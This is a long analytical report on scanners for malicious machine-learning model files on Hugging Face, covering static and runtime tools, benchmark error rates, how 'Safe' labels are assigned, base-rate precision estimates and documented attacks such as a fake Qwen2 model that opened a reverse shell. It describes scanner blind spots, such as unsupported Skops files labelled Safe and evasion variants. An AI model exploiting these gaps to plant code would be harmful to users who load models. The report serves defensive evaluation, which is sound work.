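DITTO's accuracy depends on the language model it uses. Over three runs of the benchmark, it produced 20 false alarms. In seven, the model described harmless behaviour but still labelled the file malicious. In the other 13, it lacked the information to rule out an attack. When the researchers substituted Google's Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no errors, but with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 malicious files.

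ModelShield runs the model instead. It loads the file in a separate process on a Linux machine, creates a suitable input, such as a random image, and runs a prediction. Meanwhile, it records system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or contact a server. It links each call to the loading or prediction step that caused it, to avoid flagging the machine-learning software's ordinary activity as an attack. It then compares the calls with 195 patterns of hostile behaviour, such as reading a private key and then sending data to an outside address.

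RE-MOAT, the runtime tool that Digregorio and colleagues built, instead lists the actions that a harmless model should perform during loading or prediction, and treats everything else as suspect. The list can be short because models that use the same framework behave alike. It covers PyTorch, Keras and TensorFlow with 27 distinct entries. On the PickleBall set, RE-MOAT raised no false alarms either, but it missed 21 of the 80 malicious files that the researchers tested.

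Scanners that run a model can still make errors. ModelTracer, an earlier runtime tool, missed 40 of the 84 malicious files in the original PickleBall study because it checked for only a few kinds of activity. Another, DynaHug, flagged all 336 models in Ali and Case's test. Its developers had trained it on the normal behaviour of text-generation models, so when it ran models for other tasks, it classified their behaviour as abnormal.

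Of the 37 malicious files that ModelShield missed, 23 ran without doing anything harmful. Four had defects or missing parts that stopped them from working, and one was the mislabelled model. The other nine were real threats that the test machine could not trigger. Five of these needed software packages that the machine lacked, and ModelShield detected all five once Ali and Case installed them. The other four targeted Windows. Ali and Case stress that ModelShield flagged every malicious pattern it observed. This suggests that the tool's rules are sound, but a company with Windows computers would still have received a clean result for four files that could attack those computers.

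Static scanners do not depend on the test machine in this way, and both runtime teams recommend using the two methods together. A company will miss fewer attacks if it investigates a model whenever either method raises a warning. Using a clean run to dismiss a static warning will remove many false alarms, but it will also dismiss correct warnings about attacks that did not start during the run. A clean run is better evidence when the test machine has the same operating system and packages as the machines employees will use to run the model.

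Runtime analysis has a clear advantage against disguised attacks. Ali and Case tested 29 published variants designed to avoid detection:

| Tool | Variants detected (of 29) |
|---|---|
| ModelShield | 29 |
| ModelAudit | 19 |
| Fickling | 18 |
| PickleScan | 14 |
| ModelScan | 9 |

PickleScan therefore caught 94% of the mostly familiar attacks in the PickleBall set but only 48% of these. A clean result from such a scanner is stronger evidence that a model is free of careless or well-known attacks than that it is free of attacks by someone who has studied the scanner.

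The comparison favours ModelShield somewhat. Four of the variants used a TensorFlow format that PickleScan and Fickling do not support. ModelScan and ModelAudit raised warnings about some of these four, but Ali and Case did not count these warnings as detections because the tools gave identical warnings about harmless models. For the other 25, Ali and Case chose hidden code whose effects would be visible at runtime, so the test did not measure how ModelShield handles an attack that stays inactive.

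RE-MOAT detected all 31 demonstration attacks in a separate test by its developers. Four of the attacks exploited a weakness in Keras that was not yet public, and the developers did not adjust the tool's list after writing the attacks. This supports their claim that runtime analysis can catch methods nobody has described before. They acknowledge that RE-MOAT has no defence against a model built to behave differently under observation, but they know of no such model in circulation.

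The main drawback of runtime analysis is that it is slow. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 2.3 seconds for ModelScan and less than a tenth of a second for PickleScan. One ModelShield installation can process about 4,856 models a day, so it would need two and a half years to examine the 4.47 million model versions that Protect AI had scanned by April 2025. A public database would have to run many installations in parallel, but a company that checks a few dozen models a month would hardly notice the delay.

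### Should Unsafe mean capable of harm or actually harmful?

The 23 files that ran harmlessly are hard to classify. Sixteen only printed text, and four wrote small files where they did no damage. Still, somebody had added code that runs when a user loads the model. Whether a scanner is right to flag these files depends on what its warning means.

In an article defending its policy of treating all arbitrary code execution as unsafe, Protect AI argues that inspecting the code and finding nothing wrong is not enough. An attacker, it says, can disguise hostile code as an ordinary script or as one of the custom components that machine-learning frameworks allow. According to the article, Insights DB marks such code-execution risks as Suspicious, but the database rates codes such as PAIT-PKL-100 Unsafe.

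JFrog argues that people who constantly see warnings about harmless models learn to ignore warnings. In March 2025 it counted more than 28,000 models on Hugging Face with the label "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. JFrog therefore does a further check on code that runs automatically, and reports the code only if that check finds it malicious.

Digregorio and colleagues also raise a technical objection to flagging files for what they could do. Any pickle file can run Python code, so one that only prints a message can do no more to the machine than any other. If capability alone made a file unsafe, every pickle file would be unsafe. Protect AI could reply that most pickle files do not contain code that somebody added for a purpose unrelated to the model.

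The choice of definition changes the scores considerably. If the 23 files count as harmless, ModelShield's recall in Ali and Case's test rises from 56% to 77%, because it misses 14 of 61 malicious files instead of 37 of 84. PickleScan's precision falls from 83% to about 60%, because at least 19 of its correct warnings become false alarms.

Digregorio and colleagues scored their results under both definitions. They reclassified 21 files, mostly ones that print a message, and left out three that work only on Windows:

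| Tool | False positives, original labels (254 benign) | False positives, harm-based labels (275 benign) | Missed, original labels (80 malicious) | Missed, harm-based labels (59 malicious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 16 | 35 | 7 | 5 |
| PickleBall | 52 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| ModelTracer | 1 | 1 | 38 | 17 |
| RE-MOAT | 0 | 0 | 21 | 0 |

Each tool's verdicts are the same in both sets of columns, but the scores differ. RE-MOAT goes from missing a quarter of the attacks to a perfect score, while ModelScan's precision drops from 82% to 61%. A reader who sees only one set could draw the wrong conclusion about either tool.

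Even those who prefer to judge by harm disagree about where harm begins. Ali and Case regard the four files that write to unimportant locations as harmless, but Digregorio and colleagues do not mention any such files among the 21 they reclassified. JFrog counts the model that opens the Windows calculator as a missed threat because an attacker could replace the command with a destructive one, which is close to Protect AI's argument. The DITTO researchers describe the 24 malicious files that GPT-4.1-nano missed as obvious demonstrations that do no real damage, but their benchmark still counts them as attacks.

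A company loses nothing by refusing a harmless demonstration file, such as one built to print a taunt, but refusing a popular image-recognition model because it contains getattr may delay a project or lead employees to bypass the check. The 16 benign models that PickleScan flagged are therefore a better guide to the burden of false alarms than the demonstrations, and the fall in its precision to 60% makes the scanner look more troublesome than it would be in practice.

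The definition also affects what a clean result means. JFrog may clear a model that runs code when loaded if it judges the code harmless, so a company that forbids all such code cannot rely on JFrog's verdict to enforce its policy.

### What the benchmarks leave untested

In every study described here, the researchers tested a tool of their own and reported that it had an advantage over the others. They also chose the models, the versions of competing tools and the rules for counting a warning. The difference between PickleScan's two false-alarm rates shows how much such choices can matter. The results may still be accurate, and some of the unfavourable ones are published. Ali and Case give a cause for each of ModelShield's 37 misses, and Digregorio and colleagues include the labels under which RE-MOAT does worse.

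The PickleBall and DITTO benchmarks contain only pickle-based models, so they provide no error rates for the Keras, ONNX or GGUF files that the databases also assess. Neither benchmark tests for backdoors in a model's calculation. Most of their malicious files predate the tests, so recall on new attacks is likely to be lower than the reported figures.

The samples are also small for judging a database with millions of entries. ModelShield raised no false alarms on 252 models, which is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 1.2% at 95% confidence. At that rate, scanning a million models would produce about 12,000 false alarms. Larger samples can narrow this uncertainty, and Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on 145,000 models from public hubs.

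The biggest gap for database users is that none of these benchmarks includes Guardian, the commercial scanner behind Insights DB, or the scanner behind JFrog's site. PickleScan's results apply fairly directly to Hugging Face's own pickle labels. Protect AI developed both ModelScan and Guardian, but ModelScan's results are only weak evidence about Guardian because Guardian also draws on huntr reports and analyses pickle code more deeply. Neither ModelScan's 89% recall nor any other figure in these tables gives a company the error rate of an Insights DB verdict.

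## Known exploits uploaded to Hugging Face

The benchmarks omit Guardian and JFrog's scanner, but a small live experiment on Hugging Face included them. Digregorio and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano found six new flaws in Keras and Skops and wrote a file to exploit each one. With Hugging Face's explicit permission, they uploaded the files and recorded how its scanners labelled them.

The researchers ran the test several weeks after the flaws became public, so vendors had some time to write new rules. Each file opened a command shell, a program that accepts operating system commands, and they did nothing to disguise it. A scanner that missed these files would therefore miss attacks that anyone could copy.

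Public exploits stay useful to attackers because many people install old software. Keras 3.9.0, which fixed the first of the flaws, came out on 5 March 2025. It was the most downloaded version over the next three weeks, but the second most downloaded was a version from 2023, with 1.1 million downloads.

For comparison, the researchers also uploaded ordinary Keras models in three versions. Two of the three had a Lambda layer, which can hold any Python expression. The layer opened a command shell in one and did nothing in the other. The researchers saved each version in the modern .keras format and the older HDF5 format. The HDF5 model with the malicious layer was identical to one of the six exploits, which left eleven different files, seven malicious and four harmless.

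### Results by file

PickleScan classified all eleven files as "not a pickle", and ClamAV reported "No issue" for every one. The table shows the results from the other two scanners and the final label that Hugging Face displayed.

| File | Malicious? | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit, CVE-2025-1550 | Yes | Unsafe | Not detected | Unsafe |
| Keras exploit, CVE-2025-8747 and CVE-2025-9906 | Yes | Suspicious | Queued | Suspicious |
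| Keras exploit, CVE-2025-9905 (malicious Lambda layer, HDF5) | Yes | No label | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Malicious Lambda layer, .keras | Yes | Not detected | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Skops exploit, CVE-2025-54413 | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops exploit, CVE-2025-54412 | Yes | No issue | Not a model | Safe |
| Skops exploit, CVE-2025-54886 (a pickle file) | Yes | Detected | Detected | Unsafe |
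| Harmless Lambda layer, .keras | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Harmless Lambda layer, HDF5 | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| No Lambda layer, .keras | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |
| No Lambda layer, HDF5 | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Protect AI and JFrog each flagged three of the seven malicious files. Their results overlapped on only one file, so together they flagged five.

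Protect AI's clearest success with Keras was detecting the exploit for CVE-2025-1550, which the researchers had expected because Protect AI had already extended Guardian to cover that flaw. JFrog missed the same file. A scanner may lack a rule for a flaw that has a public CVE record, so a company worried about a particular flaw has to ask the vendor whether its scanner covers it.

JFrog never returned a result for the second Keras exploit. The researchers uploaded it with the others and then again, but its status stayed at "Queued" both times, which suggests a problem with this file rather than a busy scanner. JFrog knew about the flaw because one of its own researchers had independently reported part of it, but Hugging Face users still saw no scan result from the company.

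PickleScan wrongly labelled one malicious pickle, whose name ended in .skops, "not a pickle". When the researchers uploaded the same file under other names, PickleScan flagged it with some extensions, including .pkl, and ignored it with others. It evidently used the name to determine whether to scan the contents. Protect AI and JFrog both recognised the file despite its name. A company that writes its own checks should make them identify a file's format from its contents.

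### Harmless and malicious Lambda layers

Protect AI marked the harmless Lambda layers as Suspicious under PAIT-KERAS-100, the identifier for a layer that can run code on loading. Every Lambda layer can do that, so the warning fits Protect AI's policy of flagging what a file could do. The malicious .keras model also had a Lambda layer and should have received at least the same warning under that policy, but it passed.

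Protect AI also had a stronger rule, PAIT-KERAS-101, for arbitrary code found in the layer. In June 2025, it reported findings under both rules for another repository, MustEr/test2. The scanner therefore had suitable rules but failed to apply them to an undisguised attack.

JFrog labelled the harmless layers Unsafe and stated that they contained malicious code, although the layers did nothing. These warnings are wrong even by JFrog's own standard of reporting only malicious code. Hugging Face describes JFrog's scanner as built to reduce false positives.

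JFrog labeled both malicious Lambda models correctly. However, a scanner that labeled every Lambda layer Unsafe would have produced the same four results, so the test gives no evidence that JFrog's scanner could distinguish a harmful layer from a harmless one. A reviewer who receives such a warning still has to read the code in the layer.

Protect AI's general warning has remained in use since the test. In March 2026, Palo Alto Networks listed the warning, with a rating of Suspicious, for the repository onda01/poc-keras-safe-mode-bypass. The repository's name suggests that it demonstrates an attack on Keras's security setting.

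### Unsupported formats labelled Safe

The most serious errors concern the two exploits in the Skops format, which target flaws rated 8.7 out of 10 for severity. None of the four scanners supported the format. Protect AI had no threat definitions for it but reported "No issue", while JFrog returned "not a model". Hugging Face then labelled both files Safe.

Hugging Face introduced Skops in 2022 as a more secure way to share models. Users who had installed Skops 0.12.0 or later already had the fixes for both flaws, which gave them protection that the scan did not.

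"No threat found" and "not assessed" need different labels because the risks differ. Suppose a hub has 10,000 models, ten of them malicious. If a scanner catches nine of the ten, the risk that a cleared model is malicious falls from one in 1,000 to roughly one in 10,000. If the scanner cannot read the models' format, the risk is still one in 1,000. Labelling both groups Safe hides this tenfold difference and gives attackers a reason to choose a format that nobody checks.

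A company can treat "no threat found" as one piece of evidence in the model's favour, but "not assessed" provides no such evidence, so the company needs to inspect the file, run it in isolation or choose another format.

JFrog's "not a model" label at least suggests that no analysis took place, but it wrongly implies that there was nothing to analyse. Digregorio and colleagues ask hubs to make their labels more transparent. Hubs could, for example, use separate labels for unsupported formats, pending scans and failed scans, and reserve "Safe" for files that at least one suitable scanner has finished examining.

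### When the most severe label wins

Hugging Face's final label for a file matched the most severe one any scanner assigned, so one scanner could make up for another's misses. For example, only Protect AI detected the CVE-2025-1550 exploit, but its warning was enough to mark the file Unsafe. Hugging Face similarly warns users about a whole repository if any file in it is unsafe.

Under this rule, adding a scanner can never increase the number of missed attacks, but it can never reduce the number of false alarms either. Suppose each of four scanners wrongly flags 6% of harmless models, about PickleScan's rate in Ali and Case's test, and their errors are independent. Each scanner passes a harmless model 94% of the time, so the chance that all four pass it is:

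0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 ≈ 0.78

Among 10,000 harmless models, one scanner would flag 600, and at least one of the four scanners would flag about 2,200, or 22%.

The true combined false-alarm rate depends on how much the scanners' errors overlap. It would stay at 6% if all four flagged the same harmless models and reach 24% if no two flagged the same one. In the experiment, Protect AI and JFrog flagged the same two harmless models, so combining them added no false alarms, although it raised both labels from Suspicious to Unsafe.

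Overlap matters just as much for missed attacks. Two scanners that each catch 50 of 100 attacks will together catch only 50 if they catch the same ones, about 75 if their results are independent, and all 100 if each catches exactly what the other misses. In the experiment, Protect AI and JFrog each caught three files but caught five together, because they missed largely different files. PickleScan and ClamAV added none to that total. More scanners would not have caught the two Skops exploits unless at least one could read the Skops format.

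Requiring two scanners to agree before a hub warns users would not have prevented either false alarm on these eleven files, because Protect AI and JFrog agreed on both. It would also have removed four of the five correct warnings. Agreement between scanners is weak evidence of an attack when both react to the same harmless feature.

The same caution applies to VirusTotal, whose results Hugging Face added alongside those of its other scanners after the test. VirusTotal planned to add PickleScan, and Cisco, which develops ClamAV, states that VirusTotal already uses ClamAV. A VirusTotal warning may therefore repeat one from a tool that Hugging Face already runs. VirusTotal is most useful when the detection comes from an engine that Hugging Face does not otherwise use.

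### What eleven files can show

A single wrong label shows that Safe could appear on a file that no scanner could assess, but eleven files are too few to estimate how often this happens. Two of the seven malicious files received a Safe label. Even if those seven were a random sample of attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 4% to 71%.

The researchers built most of the seven exploits from flaws they had just discovered in two frameworks that advertise secure loading, and only one exploit was a pickle file. Because this was not a random sample, scanners may do better on older and more common attacks. The false alarm count is also inflated, because the two harmless Lambda models differ only in file format and are nearly the same test.

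A separate upload shows that the gaps extended to pickle, a common format. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the security company placed a malicious pickle file in a test repository on Hugging Face and that the hub's scanners did not detect it. Trail of Bits was presenting its own scanner and had picked the file to make its point, so this result doesn't provide an error rate either.

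Digregorio and colleagues had no scanner of their own in this test, although they later built RE-MOAT.

### Changes to the scanners and their documentation

Cisco announced that ClamAV can now detect deserialization risks in common model formats such as .pt and .pkl. None of the eleven files had those endings, so ClamAV's "No issue" result for every file does little to test that claim. The announcement is undated, but it puts the number of models on Hugging Face at nearly 1.9 million. Digregorio and colleagues cite 2.1 million, which suggests that the announcement came before they finished their paper.

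Hugging Face's documentation is an unreliable guide to what its scanners now do. In July 2026 its guide to pickle scanning still stated that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits. The guide listed only two types of scan, leaving out Protect AI and JFrog, and described safetensors as an experiment. The documentation's security menu included pages on Protect AI and JFrog but none on VirusTotal, and the documentation did not state whether a VirusTotal detection changes a file's final label.

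In March 2025, Hugging Face wrote that its malware scanner ran at each commit or when somebody visited a repository page. By July 2026, Hugging Face mentioned only commits. If the newer text is complete, a repository with no new commits could keep a scan result from before the scanner was able to detect a newer attack.

The July 2026 pages on malware, pickle files and JFrog do not mention a label for unsupported formats, and nothing in them suggests that Hugging Face would now treat the Skops exploits differently. Hugging Face and the vendors could repeat the test, because the researchers published their files or the scripts that generate them. Missing warnings were still a problem in November 2026, when the hub gave none for a malicious repository that contained no weights, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

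## Mass scans of public models and how many warnings are right

Eleven test files are too few to estimate how many malicious models a hub contains or how often its warnings are correct. Several companies and research teams have scanned far larger samples. Their totals range from five malicious models to 51,700 models with security issues, and both figures can be accurate because the teams counted different things.

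### Models that could run code

Protect AI's *Taking Security at Face Value* reports an early scan of over 400,000 Hugging Face models with ModelScan, its free scanner. ModelScan found 3,354 models, a little under 1%, that used functions able to run arbitrary code during loading or prediction. Hugging Face had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe, mostly because its own scanner then covered only pickle files. Protect AI argued that Hugging Face's checks could give users "a false sense of security". All 3,354 models could run code, but the company described the hostile behaviour of only one in detail.

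The later scans with Guardian, Protect AI's commercial scanner, covered much more of the hub. By 1 April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and identified 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, an average of nearly seven per flagged model. One model can produce several issues because it may contain several files and exist in several versions. For a company estimating how common flagged models are, 51,700 is the relevant number. If each of those models has its own repository, Guardian flagged about 3.7% of the repositories it scanned.

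That is more than four times the rate in the early scan. Guardian covers more formats and techniques than ModelScan did, and its total includes Suspicious findings as well as Unsafe ones. Protect AI flags the ability to run code regardless of the code's purpose, so neither total is a count of attacks.

The number of flagged models in Insights DB also seems to have fallen. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected the names of every flagged model they could find in the database as of January 2026. They found 16,977, a third of the total Protect AI announced nine months earlier, and do not explain the difference. Owners may have deleted flagged repositories, Protect AI may have withdrawn warnings when it revised its rules, or the two totals may have been counted differently. Anyone who quotes either number should give its date.

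Nguyen and colleagues searched public code on GitHub for these names. The flagged model that appears most often is a tiny test model that Hugging Face itself published. Apart from test models, the most used is lxyuan/distilbert-student, a text classifier with over 655,000 downloads that appears in 449 code repositories. The researchers call all 16,977 models "vulnerable" because Insights DB flags them, but they did not inspect the model files for hostile code.

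Their study also supports flagging models for capability, because even a flag on a harmless model can be a good reason to load it more safely. They examined how public programs load 289 of the flagged models and found 554 places in the code where the flagged type of threat could matter, 553 of which had no protection against it. In 261 cases, the developer had omitted or switched off a safeguard that the software offered, such as PyTorch's weights-only loading. If an attacker took over the account behind one of these models and replaced the file, programs that fetch the latest version would run the attacker's code.

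### Models that do harm

Other teams counted only models whose code they judged malicious, and their totals are far smaller.

*Models Are Codes* (2024) introduces MalHug, a tool that extracts suspicious code from model files and analyses what it does. The technology company Ant Group ran it on more than 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets and found 91 malicious models and nine malicious scripts for loading datasets. Some of the models stole passwords, and some opened a reverse shell, a connection through which an attacker controls the victim's machine.

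Digregorio and colleagues used RE-MOAT, their runtime tool, on PyTorch and Keras files from 40,162 Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. They collected 88,789 files and discarded the roughly 12% that needed additional software to run. RE-MOAT flagged 23 of the remaining 77,974. The researchers inspected all 23 by hand and confirmed that each was malicious.

The count of 23 is probably too low, because RE-MOAT loaded the files without using them to make predictions, and it ignores added code that only prints a message. The researchers also did not check the files it passed, so the results show RE-MOAT's precision but not its recall.

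Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 came from Hugging Face, 30,000 from ModelScope and 10,000 from Kaggle. They confirmed 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. Nineteen of the 41 did nothing harmful until after loading, so a test like RE-MOAT's would have missed them. The team kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models among another 224,164.

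The scan that covered the most repositories looked for the narrowest range of attacks. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. It found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. The scan searched GGUF files only for programs hidden at the end of the file and for tampered chat templates, which are small scripts that prepare a user's message for the model. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, so the rate of malicious models should be calculated from that number. The scan would not have detected malicious pickle files in the other three million repositories.

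| Scan | What it examined | What it counted | Findings | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan, early scan | Over 400,000 models | Functions that can run code | 3,354 | About 840 |
| Guardian, to April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | Unsafe or suspicious models | 51,700 | About 3,700 |
| MalHug, 2024 | Over 705,000 models | Malicious code | 91 | 13 |
| RE-MOAT, files from repositories updated in 2025 | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files | Harmful actions during loading | 23 | 29 |
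| ModelShield, March to May 2026 | 105,000 Hugging Face models | Harmful actions during loading or prediction | 41 | 39 |
| ModelShield, to August 2026 | 224,164 Hugging Face models | Harmful actions during loading or prediction | 105 | 47 |
| GGUF scan, November 2026 | 226,310 repositories with GGUF files | Hidden programs and tampered templates | 5 | 2 |

In the last column, scans for capability flag between about 1% and 4% of models, while scans for harm find between 2 and 47 malicious models in 100,000. Much of the variation within each type of scan comes from the formats covered, the age of the models and whether the scan counted files, models or repositories.

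### Demonstrations among the malicious models

Even the scans for harm include many models that were not meant to attack anyone. Most of the 41 models that Ali and Case list appear to be researchers' demonstrations that a scanner can be fooled, and rewards from programmes such as huntr may have prompted some of them. Of the 41, 31 have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, as in picklescan-bypass-poc, and two accounts uploaded 15. When ModelShield detected the models, 35 had no recorded downloads and none had more than 192.

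Ali and Case describe only two of the 41, and two of the 105 they found later, as real-world malware. By that stricter definition, the rate in the spring scan falls from 39 in 100,000 to about 2.

The demonstrations may also explain why ModelScope and Kaggle had no malicious models. At Hugging Face's rate, the 40,000 models from those two sites would have included about 16. Researchers who want to test Hugging Face's scanners have to upload their files there, so the gap may reflect where researchers upload as much as where attackers do. Six weeks of uploads is too little data to conclude that the other two sites are safer.

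The same 41 models provide a test of the scanners on files from a real hub:

| Scanner | Detected (of 41) |
|---|---|
| ModelAudit | 38 |
| Fickling | 33 |
| PickleScan | 23 |
| ModelScan | 12 |

PickleScan caught only 56% of these files, compared with 94% of the malicious files in the PickleBall benchmark. The lower rate is unsurprising because many of the uploaders were trying to evade PickleScan or ModelScan, as their file names showed. The 56% is a reasonable guide to how PickleScan performs against attackers who test their files on it first, but is probably too low for careless attackers.

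Hugging Face's own warnings did worse. When ModelShield scanned the 41, Hugging Face had flagged six of them and some of the files in a seventh. The other 34 had no warning. Fourteen of those had been online for more than a week, and the remaining 20 for six days or less.

This result is puzzling because Hugging Face uses PickleScan, which caught 23 of the 41 when Ali and Case ran it themselves. They may have used a different version from Hugging Face's, or counted only the hub's strongest label as a warning. They also do not break down the hub's result by vendor, so separate recall for Protect AI or JFrog can't be calculated from it.

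### Hugging Face's labels on popular models

Companies rarely choose a three-day-old model with no downloads. *DITTO* gives a better picture of what they see when they look up a popular one. Its authors took 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between 1 July 2025 and 30 June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They searched them for files that might contain pickle data and found 9,544 that did, in 929 of the repositories. They then recorded Hugging Face's scan result for each file:

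| Hugging Face's result | Pickle-based files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No valid result | 685 | 7% |

An inspection of the pickle instructions in all 21 Unsafe files found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that used getattr for ordinary purposes. One of the 21 had about 600,000 downloads a month. Every Unsafe label in this sample was a false alarm, but with only 21 files, the true share of correct labels could be as high as 13%.

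The 685 files without a result were also harmless, according to the same inspection. They still matter for coverage because a company that looked up one of them, which had 2.6 million downloads a month, would have found no verdict. Palo Alto Networks describes Insights DB as the product of scanning every public model on Hugging Face. But Nguyen and colleagues traced 24 models that developers had built from lxyuan/distilbert-student and report that most had no scan.

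The authors of *DITTO* did not inspect the Safe and Caution files, so the census cannot show how many attacks Hugging Face missed.

### JFrog's 96%

In March 2025 JFrog analysed all the Hugging Face models that pickle scanning had marked Unsafe and concluded that more than 96% were false positives.

JFrog announced the 96% figure to promote its own scanner. The announcement does not give the number of models or list them, so nobody can check the individual judgements. However, JFrog defines malice broadly enough to count a model that only opens the Windows calculator as a threat, and a stricter definition would have produced even more false positives.

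The announcement also uses the same percentage in a different claim, that JFrog's scanner "eliminates 96% of current false positives". Suppose scanners flag 100 models, of which 96 are harmless and four are malicious. Removing 96% of the false alarms would leave about four harmless models and the four malicious ones, so about half of the remaining warnings would be right. The first claim is about other scanners' errors, so evidence for it doesn't show that JFrog's scanner removes them. JFrog's false alarms on harmless Lambda layers in the live test are a reason to be careful with the second claim.

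### How often a warning is right

Ali and Case measured precision more openly. They ran the four static scanners on 10,000 of their models, and at least one scanner flagged 565. Manual inspection confirmed eight of the 565 as malicious. The other 557 used functions on the scanners' lists for harmless purposes. Precision was therefore:

8 ÷ 565 ≈ 1.4%

With only eight correct warnings, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 2.8%.

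The main reason for such a low figure is that malicious models are rare. Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, makes this precise. It needs the base rate *b*, the scanner's recall *r*, and its false-alarm rate *f*, which is the share of harmless models that it flags. The chance that a flagged model is malicious is:

(r × b) ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

PickleScan's results in the PickleBall benchmark give an *r* of 94% and an *f* of 6.3%. The eight confirmed attacks in the sample give a base rate of 8 in 10,000. Among 10,000 models, PickleScan would then flag 7.5 of the eight malicious ones on average, and 634 of the 9,992 harmless ones:

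7.5 ÷ (7.5 + 634) ≈ 1.2%

About one warning in 85 would be right. A warning still has some value, because a flagged model is about 15 times as likely to be malicious as one chosen at random.

The close match with the measured 1.4% is partly luck. The measured figure pools four scanners, which raises the number of false alarms in the sample because two of them raised far more than PickleScan in the benchmark. But the benchmark contains only pickle-based models, while a hub also has many files, such as safetensors, in which a pickle scanner finds nothing to flag, and this lowers the number.

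A company checking a pickle file should use the base rate for pickle files. All 41 of ModelShield's detections were in formats that can contain pickle data. Suppose one model in ten contains pickle data, which is close to the share of repositories in the popular sample, and all eight attacks are among those 1,000 models. The base rate is then 8 in 1,000. PickleScan would flag 7.5 malicious models and 63 harmless ones, which raises precision to 11%.

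No team has measured the precision of Insights DB in this way, but the hub-wide counts allow a rough estimate. Guardian flagged about 3,700 repositories in 100,000, and ModelShield found 39 malicious models in 100,000. Even if Guardian had flagged every malicious model, only about one flagged model in 94 would be malicious. The comparison is inexact because the two scans are a year apart. Guardian's total also includes findings rated Suspicious, so warnings rated Unsafe may be right more often.

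### What a clean result is worth

The same rule gives the chance that a model is malicious although the scanner did not flag it:

((1 − r) × b) ÷ ((1 − r) × b + (1 − f) × (1 − b))

With the benchmark figures and a base rate of 8 malicious models in 10,000, PickleScan would pass 9,358 of every 10,000 models, including about 0.5 malicious ones on average. A model that passes the scan has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being malicious, compared with 1 in 1,250 before the scan.

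The result depends heavily on recall. This table keeps the false-alarm rate at 6.3% and compares PickleScan's recall in the benchmark, 94%, with its recall on the 41 models from Hugging Face, 56%:

| Base rate | Recall | Chance that a flagged model is malicious | Chance that an unflagged model is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 in 10,000 (ModelShield's spring scan) | 94% | 0.6% | 1 in 40,000 |
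| 3.9 in 10,000 | 56% | 0.3% | 1 in 5,500 |
| 8 in 10,000 (the static scanners' sample) | 94% | 1.2% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 8 in 10,000 | 56% | 0.7% | 1 in 2,700 |
| 80 in 10,000 (pickle files only, as supposed above) | 94% | 11% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 80 in 10,000 | 56% | 7% | 1 in 270 |

A clean result makes an attack about 16 times less likely at 94% recall, but only halves the risk at 56%. The chance of an attack in an unflagged model is small in every row, mainly because few models were malicious to begin with.

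All these figures treat the model as a random draw from the hub, and a company should check whether that assumption fits its own case. Long-established models from known organisations probably have a much lower base rate of harmful files, so both a warning and a clean result are more likely to concern a harmless file. New uploads from unknown accounts may have a higher base rate.

The base rates also include demonstrations. Counting only the two models that Ali and Case call real-world malware gives a base rate of 2 in 105,000 for their spring scan, and about one in 3,500 PickleScan warnings would concern such a model.

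The base rates leave out attacks that nobody detected. ModelShield caught only five of the eight malicious models in the sample of 10,000. Of the three it missed, two crashed the software loading them before their code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it. If ModelShield missed the same share elsewhere, its 41 detections would correspond to about 66 malicious models. Ali and Case also had the language model GPT-5.5 review the recorded behaviour of 10,000 models that ModelShield had passed, and it found one that ran a system command without permission. The eight confirmed attacks are also a minimum, because the researchers inspected only models that a static scanner had flagged.

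The calculation applies only if the scanner could read the file. If it couldn't, a model drawn from the sample of 10,000 still has a 1 in 1,250 chance of containing an attack, even if the hub labels it "Safe".

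## Attacks found in the wild

Companies need to be warned about a malicious model before they load it. Mass scans give the rate of malicious models across a whole hub, but they rarely show what a user would have seen when downloading one. The better accounts of individual attacks do record when the model appeared, how many downloads it had and whether any scanner had flagged it.

### A fake Qwen2 model and a fake add-on

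ModelShield, which runs models and records what they do, found 41 malicious models on Hugging Face in spring 2026. Ali and Case describe two of them as real-world malware.

Somebody uploaded LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model on 27 March 2026 and presented it as a Qwen2 language model. Such a model would have needed about 300 MB of weights, but the weights file was only 10.2 kB and held a single command. When a user loaded the model, the command opened a reverse shell to a server in Amazon's cloud.

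None of Hugging Face's scanners flagged the model, so anyone who checked the hub's labels would have found no warning, although the file's size alone was a reason not to load it. ModelShield detected the model three days after the upload, when it had 108 downloads. Ali and Case reported it, and Hugging Face removed it within two days.

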